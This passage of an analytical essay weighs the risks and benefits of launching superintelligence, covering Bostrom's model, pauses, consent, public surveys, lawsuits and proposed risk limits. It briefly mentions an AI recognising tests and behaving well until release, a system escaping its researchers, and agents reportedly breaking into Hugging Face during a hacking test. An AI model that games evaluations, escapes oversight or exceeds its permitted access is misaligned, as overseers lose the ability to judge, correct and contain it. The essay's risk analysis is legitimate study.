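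By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Dangerous systems usually fail the test, so passing lowers the estimate to 24% and failing raises it to 64%. People can then launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it doesn't, which is better than fixing the date in advance. However, the tests are crude and can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one, but seldom one with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk.

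Real tests could be worse than this, because a system that recognised a test might behave well until its release, and passing would then be little evidence that it was safe. Bostrom also says that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision. A company that had spent years racing to launch, with investors waiting, might find reasons to discount a failure.

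The advice to move fast is the riskiest part of the plan, because its benefits depend on a later pause that may never happen. According to Bostrom, the leading developers are only a few months apart, so none could pause for long without losing its lead. A system clever enough to speed up safety research may also be clever enough to escape from the people studying it. Unless developers can guarantee the pause, moving fast now may only bring the danger closer. But if only one pause is possible, using it years too early would leave none for the period when research is most productive.

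### Whether longer life needs superintelligence

All these calculations treat superintelligence as the only way to a much longer life. If ordinary research could achieve the same 1,400 years, superintelligence would add nothing to lifespan, and the case for taking the risk would rest entirely on better lives.

In a less extreme example, Bostrom supposes that people become confident that new medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. If they then delayed superintelligence by 50 years, their risk of dying before it arrived would be about the same as their current risk of dying over less than ten years. The first five years would carry the normal risk, and the next 45 about a tenth of it, equivalent to another four and a half years at the normal rate. Safety researchers would gain half a century, with a fairly small increase in people's risk of dying before superintelligence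 arrived.

No such breakthrough is in sight, but AI already helps medicine, though the pace depends largely on patients and trials. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a biological target for treating a deadly scarring of the lungs and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. It began the project in 2019 and published the first trial in patients in 2025. In the 12-week trial of 71 people, those on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. The result is encouraging, but only larger and longer trials can show whether the drug keeps people alive.

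AI can reach patients faster when it improves something that hospitals already do. In a Swedish trial that began in 2021, radiologists examined breast scans from more than 100,000 women, using AI for half of the women. With AI, they found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. Even in this case, researchers had to follow the women for two years to learn how many cancers appeared between screenings. Earlier detection also prevents only some of the deaths from this one disease.

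These examples weaken Andreessen's claim, because governments could restrict the most powerful general systems and still allow AI that reads scans or designs drugs. A broad pause that also stopped medical AI would cause more deaths, so the number of deaths from delay depends on what a pause covers. But neither example suggests that specialised AI will soon stop people from ageing, so someone who wants to live for centuries can reasonably think superintelligence offers better odds.

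Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then time to spread around the world. A superintelligence would face some of the same obstacles, yet his model lets death rates fall as soon as one succeeds. Perhaps a superintelligence could predict a drug's effects so well that trials became unnecessary, but people would have to trust those predictions enough to take a drug that hadn't been through trials.

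If the treatments arrived ten years after the launch, about 8% of people would die first, but the 97% limit would hardly move. Whether the treatments would work at all matters far more. If a successful superintelligence had only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, the average after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit would fall from 97% to 77%. It would still be very high because even a small chance of such a long life raises the average a lot.

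### Whether a pause would become permanent

In November 2026, two posts on the discussion site LessWrong took opposite views of what would happen after a pause. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that if people stopped AI development, there is little risk they would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. Grace compares refusing to stop for that reason to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put out the flames in case you can never get warm again. Grace argues that later generations are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters believe.

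*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now could mean it is never built. On this account, AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and a huge rise in investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause would probably scare investors away and be very hard to reverse.

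This is a good reason to expect AI development to restart slowly, but it gives little reason to think it would never restart. By wolajacy's own account, chips would keep improving after the money had gone. Building a powerful AI would therefore get cheaper, and somebody would probably want to try eventually. Bostrom lists this among the dangers of a pause, since a sudden jump in AI built on years of accumulated hardware could be harder to control than gradual progress.

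Grace and wolajacy may also disagree more about what counts as a long time than about the future. A 50-year delay would be trivial on Bostrom's 2003 view, but close to permanent for people now alive, because roughly half of them would die before it ended. A permanent ban would be a disaster on both views if superintelligence is the only way to settle the galaxies or defeat ageing.

Some earlier pauses ended, while others have lasted. Biologists halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules about two years later, and surgeons returned to heart transplants once they could control rejection. But dozens of countries banned cloning human beings around the turn of the century and have kept their bans. Cloning a person would benefit very few people, while AI is already valuable to companies, armies and patients, so there would be much more pressure to lift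 a ban on AI.

Bostrom suggests that people might keep extending a temporary pause whenever the date for restarting arrived. Healthy people in middle age could always see a reason to wait another decade, and by the time they were old, younger people would be in charge. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or international body controlled the decision.

Some supporters of a pause want a very long one. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes plans for a worldwide halt lasting decades, during which people would study AI safety, find ways to make humans more intelligent, or "fortify" the pause so that it could continue indefinitely. If supporters fortified the pause, Grace's confidence that people could easily restart AI development would be misplaced.

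How likely permanence has to be before it outweighs the benefits of a pause depends on how dangerous the launch would be. Suppose a five-year pause would halve the risk of catastrophe, and that about 4% of people would die during it. Ignoring the value of ordinary lifespans, which is small beside 1,400 years, the chance that someone now alive benefits is:

| Initial risk | Launch now | Launch after the pause | The pause is worse if its chance of becoming permanent exceeds |
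|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.96 × 90% = 86% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.96 × 75% = 72% | 31% |

Someone who puts the initial risk at 20% therefore has to take even a small chance of a permanent ban seriously. At Irving's estimate of 50%, wolajacy would need to show that a permanent ban was quite likely. These limits apply to someone who cares only about living people and expects superintelligence to bring extremely long lives. They would be higher if the expected gains in lifespan were smaller.

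The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom thinks it is greatest under a strictly enforced international ban, which would leave nowhere for development to continue. It is smallest when a leading company pauses only until a competitor catches up. Alexander defends a plan of this kind as a fallback if governments can't agree on a worldwide halt. The safety-minded companies would coordinate a pause for as long as they were jointly ahead, perhaps two or six months, and spend that time on safety research with the most advanced systems available.

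In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving supports a pause that could begin earlier. One company would stop its work on more capable AI and move the staff to safety research and existing products. If this failed to persuade its rivals to stop, it would resume training. It would keep its staff and could still earn money, so it could restart more easily than an industry whose investors had left. But Irving warns that a company might struggle to stick to the condition for resuming, because it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following.

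## Consent, fairness and compensation when everyone is exposed to AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and surgery describes the odds fairly but is much weaker as a justification. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without asking commits assault, however good the odds. A heart patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only their own life and is free to refuse, whereas a company that pauses or resumes AI development, or launches a system, decides for everybody.

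Operations to separate conjoined twins are a closer analogy to AI. In 2003 Ladan and Laleh Bijani, Iranian sisters joined at the head, had separation surgery in Singapore. Doctors had warned that one or both might die, but the sisters insisted, and both died. If only one sister had wanted the operation, it's hard to imagine a reputable surgeon performing it, even though refusing would have left the willing sister in a life she wanted to escape. A decision about superintelligence similarly affects all eight billion people, since launching it puts unwilling people at risk and preventing the launch denies willing people a chance of a longer life.

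### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström begins his 2025 paper on AI with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to release GPT-5. He notes that nobody can reliably estimate the risk from a new model, that far more is at stake than in the taxi, and that the driver, unlike Altman, asked his passengers. He thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver's.

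He is right about the unknown risk and the missing permission, but the larger stakes count both for and against taking the risk. A 1% chance of losing 40 years of life is an expected loss of about 3,500 hours, which is absurd to accept to save five minutes. But if one passenger were having a heart attack, and reaching the hospital five minutes sooner would raise his chance of survival from 50% to 60%, he might sensibly beg the driver to jump. The other two would gain nothing and could sensibly refuse. In Bostrom's view, everyone in the taxi is ill, though some are much closer to death than others.

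Häggström's paper is dated the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, and no catastrophe followed the release. This is weak evidence that the release was safe, because a release with a 1% risk of catastrophe would also avoid one 99 times out of 100.

### Consent from eight billion people

Medical consent gives each patient a veto. Häggström accepts that giving everyone on Earth a veto would stop all large projects, including those that made the world rich. He also cites Hansson's view that a process without a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because people can't opt out. He therefore asks for democratic approval, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He thinks AI companies need this approval even if nobody dies, because successful AI would transform work and the rest of society.

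Democratic approval would be much better than a decision by a few executives, but it differs from a patient's consent. Patients on a hospital ward can't vote to operate on someone who refuses. About three in ten people worldwide are under 18, and many adults live in countries without free elections. Parents and governments would have to decide for them, as they did in the disputes over inoculation.

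*Where Should Society Draw the Line* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) develops mathematical rules for when a society should count as consenting to something. The rules are meant for decisions such as which answers a chatbot may give, but they also fit AI policy. Each voter ranks a list of options and marks the acceptable ones. Society should withhold consent from an option if too few voters accept it, it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

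Their main rule for protecting minorities lets a group block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer the same large set of options on the list to it. If the group makes up a share *s* of the voters, that set must be more than 1 − *s* of the list.

Suppose the list contains ten AI policies, from launching superintelligence immediately to banning it forever. A group of 30% of voters can block the immediate launch, even if the other 70% support it, provided everyone in the group prefers the same eight or nine other policies to it. They need at least eight because the number must exceed 70% of ten. Another 30% can block a permanent ban in the same way, which leaves the policies in between.

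If the only options are to launch now or never, however, only half the list ranks above the worse option, so a group needs more than half the voters to block it, and minorities have no protection. Whoever writes the list therefore has a lot of power over what counts as consent. Bostrom's simplest model offers only these two options, which would be the worst framing to put to a vote.

The mathematics also supports Häggström's rejection of individual vetoes. As Dong and colleagues note, the economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that if groups have more veto power than their share of the voters, every option can end up vetoed. If everybody had a veto, some people would use it against the launch and others against the ban. But the minority rule is based only on how people rank the options and which ones they accept, so an objection from someone who fears for their children's lives counts no more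 than one from someone who dislikes the expense.

### Bostrom's replies to his critics

In his 2026 criticism of Bostrom, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He points out that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, which he thinks shows a "shockingly elitist mindset". He also objects that the paper measures people's wellbeing instead of asking what they want. Häggström expects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd. He considers it paternalistic to reply that these people misunderstand their own interests, and thinks such paternalism is particularly dangerous when everyone might die.

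Bostrom answered similar complaints in an online discussion of the paper. One critic said he had replaced the patient with a utilitarian planner who decides when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the odds can help. People can also study the consequences of AI policies without settling who ought to choose between them. Bostrom expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people should try to influence them.

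The first part of this reply is fair, because a doctor who explains the odds hasn't operated on anyone. The second part is less convincing, because if the process is likely to be illegitimate, we should demand a better one before advising the people in charge to move quickly. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he ends the paper with a slogan in favour of speed, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He conceded in the discussion that people might well quote his conclusions without the qualifications.

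Other critics objected to his counting only the interests of people now alive. They argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he regards this view as only one part of a more plausible mixture of views. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, and leave those generations large debts.

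Government spending suggests that people care less about the distant future than about the present. But a critic pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity ends. Many living people want their children to have children, or want their language or religion to survive them. A view that counts only existing people can include these wishes, which would lower the level of risk that people should accept.

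### What risk the public would accept

Surveys can partly test Häggström's guess about ordinary people. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians that asked about risks and benefits together. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, 20 extra years alone would justify a 33% risk of extinction, or 11% after he allows for discounting and risk aversion. Some respondents may have taken "catastrophe" to mean something less than extinction, which would make them even more cautious than these figures suggest.

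The survey doesn't fully support Häggström's expectation that most people would reject such a bargain outright. If half refused a 1% risk, a large share of the others may have been willing to take it. A government that followed the majority could end up taking a gamble that almost half the population rejects.

Noetel also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Someone who cared only about their own chance of receiving 1,400 years of life should refuse this delay. About 8% of people would die during it, so the average person's chance of benefiting would fall from 95% to about 91.5% (0.92 × 99.5%). A majority supported even a 50-year delay, although roughly half of those now alive would die before it ended.

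One explanation is that most respondents care about more than their own lifespans. Another is that they don't believe AI will make anyone live for centuries, or didn't think about who would die during the delay. A better survey would include people of different ages and give them the deaths expected from both proceeding and delaying. Noetel's finding that 94% want AI to be at least as safe as commercial flights is less informative, because it doesn't show what people would give up for that safety. The League of Women Voters' answers about other technologies had the same weakness.

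American polls have mostly measured how worried people are about AI and how fast they want it developed. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Asked what American companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Most respondents (86%) would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific benefits.

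These polls are good evidence that Americans haven't agreed to a race, but poor evidence of what most people in the world think. Americans and Australians together make up less than 5% of the world's population, and surveys have often found people in China and India more enthusiastic about AI. A worldwide vote might therefore approve more risk than Häggström would like. If he accepts democratic consent as the standard, he also has to accept that outcome, provided the voters understood what they were approving.

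### Whether AI staff share the public's values

Executives and researchers might act for the public without asking it if they wanted roughly what the public wants. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay from September 2026, argues that many of them don't. It holds that a large fraction of the people developing AI believe in or lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If AI systems could feel much more pleasure than humans from the same resources, a total utilitarian might prefer a universe full of happy machines to one with people in it.

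The essay cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss a compromise that gives such machines 99.99% of resources and humans the remaining 0.01%. It also cites the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and that another 5% accept it because they think AI will be better adapted to survive. The essay concludes that utilitarian influence is an insider threat, and that the American government may eventually have good reason to block it.

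If Critch's figures are roughly right, they are alarming, because people who don't mind human extinction shouldn't develop a technology that could cause it. But the figures are one person's estimates. The essay's other evidence consists largely of connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, including who married or shared a house with whom. These connections show that the movement is influential, but reveal little about whether anyone in it would risk extinction for the sake of happy machines. The essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

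Utilitarianism can also favour caution. In 2003, Bostrom used it to argue for accepting a delay of millions of years to reduce the risk of extinction. The essay partly answers this by saying that such arguments are about protecting intelligent life in general, which might be achieved even if machines replaced people. But Bostrom's 2026 case for speed counts only humans who already exist, so people can find it attractive without caring about machines' happiness. Profit and fear of rivals can also make a company hurry, whatever its staff believe about ethics. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 of its members, and 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing human-level AI directly. Its members are mostly researchers, and many don't work at the leading companies.

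The essay's remedy would be worse than the problem if it meant officials screened employees for their moral philosophy. The remedy also wouldn't supply the missing consent, because even a surgeon who shares all of a patient's values has to ask before operating.

### Who gains from an early launch

Bostrom expects disagreements about AI similar to the one in the taxi, which arose because one passenger was dying. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, compared with 0.07% for a healthy 20-year-old. If the current risk of catastrophe is 20%, Bostrom's simple waiting rule implies that a year's delay benefits the 80-year-old only if it lowers that risk by more than 4 percentage points, while the 20-year-old benefits from any reduction above 0.06 points. Waiting a year for a safety programme that lowered the risk by one percentage point would therefore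 benefit the 20-year-old but not the 80-year-old.

People who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom therefore thinks that a prioritarian, who gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, should favour an earlier launch than his other calculations suggest. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their much lower life expectancy outweighs their younger age. Their youth therefore doesn't give them more reason to wait.

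Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans than to give the old less weight because they have already lived a long time. He asks readers to imagine a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug, with only one dose available. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. In rich countries, he thinks, people now around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. Favouring people with short lives would then also favour faster AI development.

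His example is persuasive about the drug, but it compares two people who would die at the same age. A failed launch would kill children at five or ten, so about two billion people under 15 would end up with much shorter lives than any 80-year-old who died waiting. Bostrom's prioritarian gives extra weight to those whose prospects are worst without superintelligence. A prioritarian who instead gave extra weight to those who end up worst off would have a strong reason to protect these children by waiting until the risk was low.

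The argument about poverty also depends on the benefits reaching the poor. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries would gain most. New rotavirus vaccines were slow to reach the poorest countries, although children there had the most to gain. A superintelligence might make treatments cheap enough to end such delays, but its owners would still have to share them. Cheap vaccines and clean water could help many of the same people now without putting anyone else at risk, so concern for the worst off is a better reason to fund those first.

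Bostrom adds that love for relatives probably has little effect on the best launch date, because young people might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake as much as grandparents would want to wait for their grandchildren's. This argument is reasonable about timing, but it leaves out the wish to have descendants at all, which gives both groups a reason for caution.

### A 97% chance of extinction or the certain death of 97%

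Bostrom's simplest model gives 97% as the highest risk of extinction at which an immediate launch still lengthens the average life. In a footnote, he says that the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out in the online discussion that the model therefore can't distinguish between these two bargains:

| | Gamble with everyone | Sacrifice of most people |
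|---|---|---|
| What happens | A 97% chance that everybody dies | 97% of people, chosen at random, are certain to die |
| Each person's risk | 97% | 97% |
| Average remaining life | 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years | 42 years |
| Survivors, out of 8.2 billion | Everyone or nobody | About 246 million |

The reader thought nearly everyone would find the sacrifice horrifying. But the sacrifice at least leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should consider the gamble worse. The gamble must therefore be unacceptable if the sacrifice is.

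Bostrom replied that the model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the results are the same. A lottery would also produce very unequal outcomes, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance.

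The point about life expectancy is correct, but the reader's objection also applies to the more realistic models. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's method leads to a launch when the risk is still 32%. The equivalent sacrifice would kill about 2.6 billion people. The point about killing depends on how the victims would die. If the launch had a side effect that killed 97% of people, going ahead would still be monstrous, even though nobody had set out to kill anyone.

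Contractualists who judge a policy ex ante, by each person's prospects, will find the two bargains equally good or bad if they consider only lifespans. But they can't rely on the 40-year average, because they have to justify the policy to each person. Either bargain gives a person 42 more years in expectation, so a 20-year-old with 60 years left would lose 18 and an 80-year-old with nine left would gain 33. If years are all that matter, the 80-year-old has a stronger complaint against not launching than the 20-year-old has against launching, so the ex ante test could favour a launch even at a 97% risk. To avoid this, defenders of the test can say that taking decades from someone who refuses is worse than failing to give someone else extra years. But then they are relying on the distinction between killing and withholding as well as on people's prospects.

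The ex post test gives different results for the two bargains, as it did for Steuwer's roulette wheel and gas, because the gamble might hurt nobody. That possibility matters little when the risk is 97% but a great deal when it is 1%, so a 1% chance of extinction would be much easier to justify than the certain death of 82 million people.

This is the opposite of the reader's ranking. Contractualists can narrow the gap by counting the loss of family and friends, but they can't count the objections of people who would never be born.

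### Compensation and the courts

Nobody could sue after extinction, so the threat of damages can't deter a company from risking it. A company could in principle compensate people beforehand. At the official US value of $14.2 million per expected death, it would owe each person $142,000 for a 1% risk of death. For 340 million Americans, that comes to about $48 trillion, roughly one and a half times annual US GDP. The official value is meant for much smaller risks, and people who expected to benefit from AI might accept less. Still, no AI company could afford anything close to this total, which leaves out the other 96% of humanity.

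Courts can do more about smaller harms. For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for deaths and near-deaths linked to AI. Self-driving and partly self-driving cars accounted for more than 30 fatal accidents, though it was often unclear whether the software was in control. The search also found two suicides in which people suspected that conversations with a chatbot had played a part, and more families have since gone to court.

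In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI, which denied responsibility for his death. Causation is hard to prove in such cases because people who confide in a chatbot about suicide are often already in distress. A family can receive compensation through a settlement without a court deciding what caused the death.

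A fund like those for vaccine injuries could pay families without proof of fault. But the argument for such funds is strongest when even careful manufacturers can't prevent every injury and the programme protects everyone. A chatbot that helps a child plan a suicide is more like the Ford Pinto than a vaccine, because its maker can test for the danger and reduce it, and lawsuits give companies a reason to do so.

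Two suits from November 2026 concern dangers to the general public. In one, California accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by building AI without safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability, and the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result. If California wins, AI companies will have a financial reason to prevent small losses of control, which might also make a large one less likely. However, damages for small incidents would be tiny compared with the harm a catastrophe could do.

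The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They have asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Such an order suits the danger better than damages do, because it can take effect before the people it is meant to protect have died.

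The nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. This is reasonable evidence, since a company can hardly call a danger imaginary after warning about it. But if courts punish executives for speaking about risk, others will have a reason to keep quiet, just as the Pinto verdict gave carmakers a reason not to write down their calculations. A California judge would also have to decide how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree about that. An order against five American companies also wouldn't stop their rivals in China.

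## Attempts to set a limit on acceptable AI risk, 2023 to 2026

A judge deciding whether to halt AI development would need to know how much risk is too much, but American law sets no numerical limit on the risk of human extinction. Since 2023, a few people have proposed limits or ways to set them, and their figures differ enormously.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*, naming it after the legendary scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. An existential catastrophe means extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's future. Aaronson said his own parameter might be as high as 2%.

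A 2% risk of extinction is a lot to accept just to learn things like what preceded the Big Bang. For 8.2 billion people, it means 164 million expected deaths, and many of the people at risk have little interest in such questions.

In March, Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* gave better reasons for going ahead. He explained that his 2% was a limit on acceptable risk, not an estimate. When pressed for an estimate, he also gave about 2% for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. But he thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even without AI, because of dangers such as nuclear war and climate change.

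This argument can justify accepting some risk, but how much depends on the other dangers. Suppose they have a 10% chance of destroying humanity this century, and AI would halve that to 5% but add its own risk *x*. Building AI improves humanity's chance of survival if

(1 − *x*) × 0.95 > 0.90,

so *x* can be as high as 5.3%. With smaller background dangers, the limit falls. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Together these come to about 3.5%. An AI that added a 2% risk would have to cut the 3.5% to 1.5% just to break even, mostly by preventing pandemics, and the same AI might help somebody design a virus.

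### Eight thousand expected deaths

Häggström describes the Faust parameter more broadly, as the highest extinction risk at which someone would let AI development continue. He also considers a much lower limit for a single model, one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected deaths are

8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,

which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. It is also close to the toll implied by the limit that Compton reportedly set before the Trinity test. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same arithmetic in reverse. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million expected lives, though he is very unsure how large the risk is.

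Häggström doesn't treat the 8,000 deaths as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it worth believing in God. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, and counting them raises the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. With his larger estimates, which include people in other galaxies, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ leads to trillions of expected deaths. Taking these calculations literally would rule out even crossing a street, which probably has a higher chance than that of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

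The caution is right for 10⁻³⁰ but less necessary for one in a million, which is a normal figure in safety regulation. The 8,000 deaths also include only people already alive. Häggström doesn't name his own limit, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he judges to be at least 10%.

### Adding up the releases

Häggström warns against applying a limit to each new model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When each release carries a separate 2% risk, the chance of a catastrophe by the 35th is

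1 − 0.98³⁵ = 1 − 0.493 = 50.7%.

Keeping the total at 2% over 35 releases would require a limit of about 1 in 1,700 for each.

The calculation assumes that the risks from different releases are independent, but they may not be. For example, there might be a 2% chance that today's training methods are fundamentally flawed, in which case the first release would kill everyone. If people survived it, they would know that the methods were sound, and the next 34 releases would add no risk. In practice, the risks are probably partly independent, because new models are usually more capable than old ones, and good behaviour by a weak model is limited evidence about a strong one.

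A limit on total risk also raises a political problem. Somebody would have to divide the allowance among competing companies, because otherwise one careless developer could use it all up.

### Borrowing limits from nuclear safety

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have been able to set their own limits because the public never agreed on any. In their view, engineers should estimate a risk, and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to tolerate. They hold up nuclear power as the model and quote Starr's limits for it, including a design target of 0.1 deaths a year per million people, or 1 in 10 million. (The paper also prints the target as 10⁻⁸, which is ten times stricter and seems to be a slip.)

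They also reproduce a scale that engineers use to rate protective systems by how often the systems fail when needed. The lowest level allows a failure rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the highest allows 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

Khlaaf and West don't propose a numerical limit for AI risk. They think people can judge safety only for a particular use, such as helping soldiers choose targets. They also regard extinction as a speculative danger that companies invoke to justify moving faster. Their paper therefore supports a public process for setting limits more than it supports any particular limit on extinction risk.

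Other proposals address extinction directly. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence, before building one. His proposal doesn't set a limit on that probability. The newsletter Faster, Please! describes work by economists who put the highest acceptable risk of extinction from advanced AI below 1 in 100,000, if people are as averse to risk as research suggests.

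Britain's limits on individual risk are easy to apply to extinction, because each person's risk of dying is the same as the risk that everyone dies. Limits on disasters are harder to extend to extinction. If an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, HSE's guideline would allow one that kills eight billion people once in 800 billion years. The Dutch guideline would allow it about once in 6 × 10²² years. Nobody could show that any technology meets such a standard, so these guidelines are of little use at this scale.

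### What insiders believed in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He added that the company still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

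A month later Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, published the 50% estimate. Irving expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome.

A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year. Irving gave no date for the catastrophe, but a 50% risk over ten years would be 6.7% a year. The table shows how many times these estimates exceed limits from nuclear and industrial safety:

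| Limit | Yearly risk | Hubinger (10%) | Irving (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's ceiling for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 105 times | 670 times |
| Britain's "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 10,500 times | 67,000 times |
| Starr's design target | 1 in 10 million | 105,000 times | 670,000 times |
| HSE's disaster guideline, extended to eight billion deaths | 1 in 800 billion | 8 billion times | 54 billion times |

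Hubinger's estimate is therefore two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the most lenient of these limits and almost ten orders of magnitude above the strictest. Even Aaronson's 2%, spread over a century, would be twice the British ceiling.

### Whether nuclear limits are too strict for AI

Defenders of AI development can reply that nuclear risk limits are meant for a technology people can do without. A town that refuses a reactor can get its electricity from gas, wind or solar power, and even a perfect reactor provides only electricity. Superintelligence might provide centuries of healthy life to people who will otherwise die. Patients accept risks from surgery that no regulator would allow from a power station. Bostrom's comparisons of launching now with never launching gave limits between 11% and 97%, so a 10% risk would fall below all of them.

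This is a good reason not to copy the numbers. But nuclear operators must also reduce a tolerable risk whenever they reasonably can, and a larger benefit doesn't remove that duty. If a year of safety work cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, it would save 82 million expected lives. About 62 million people would die during that year, many of whom even a successful superintelligence might not have saved. Some of the benefits can also be achieved more safely, since hospitals can use AI to read scans without anyone building a superintelligence.

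Aaronson warns that strict limits can do harm too. He blames the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s for making it expensive and so increasing fossil fuel use, though they were certain they were saving the world. If he is right, their mistake killed many people through air pollution, but countries could still change their minds and build reactors.

### Judgements instead of measured rates

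Engineers can check a reactor's calculated risk against thousands of years of combined operation. Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI can't be checked this way, because it has never happened and no one would survive to record it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. People who estimate these odds, usually called "p(doom)", also define the term differently. Some mean extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

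The people who make these estimates mostly admit that the figures are imprecise. In an online reply to a reader, Häggström wrote that the problem is too complicated for an exact calculation and that his figures come from looking at the situation as a whole. Irving doesn't claim that the 50% is precise either. It reflects researchers' continuing disagreement about fundamental questions, which Irving expects to last until it is too late to change course.

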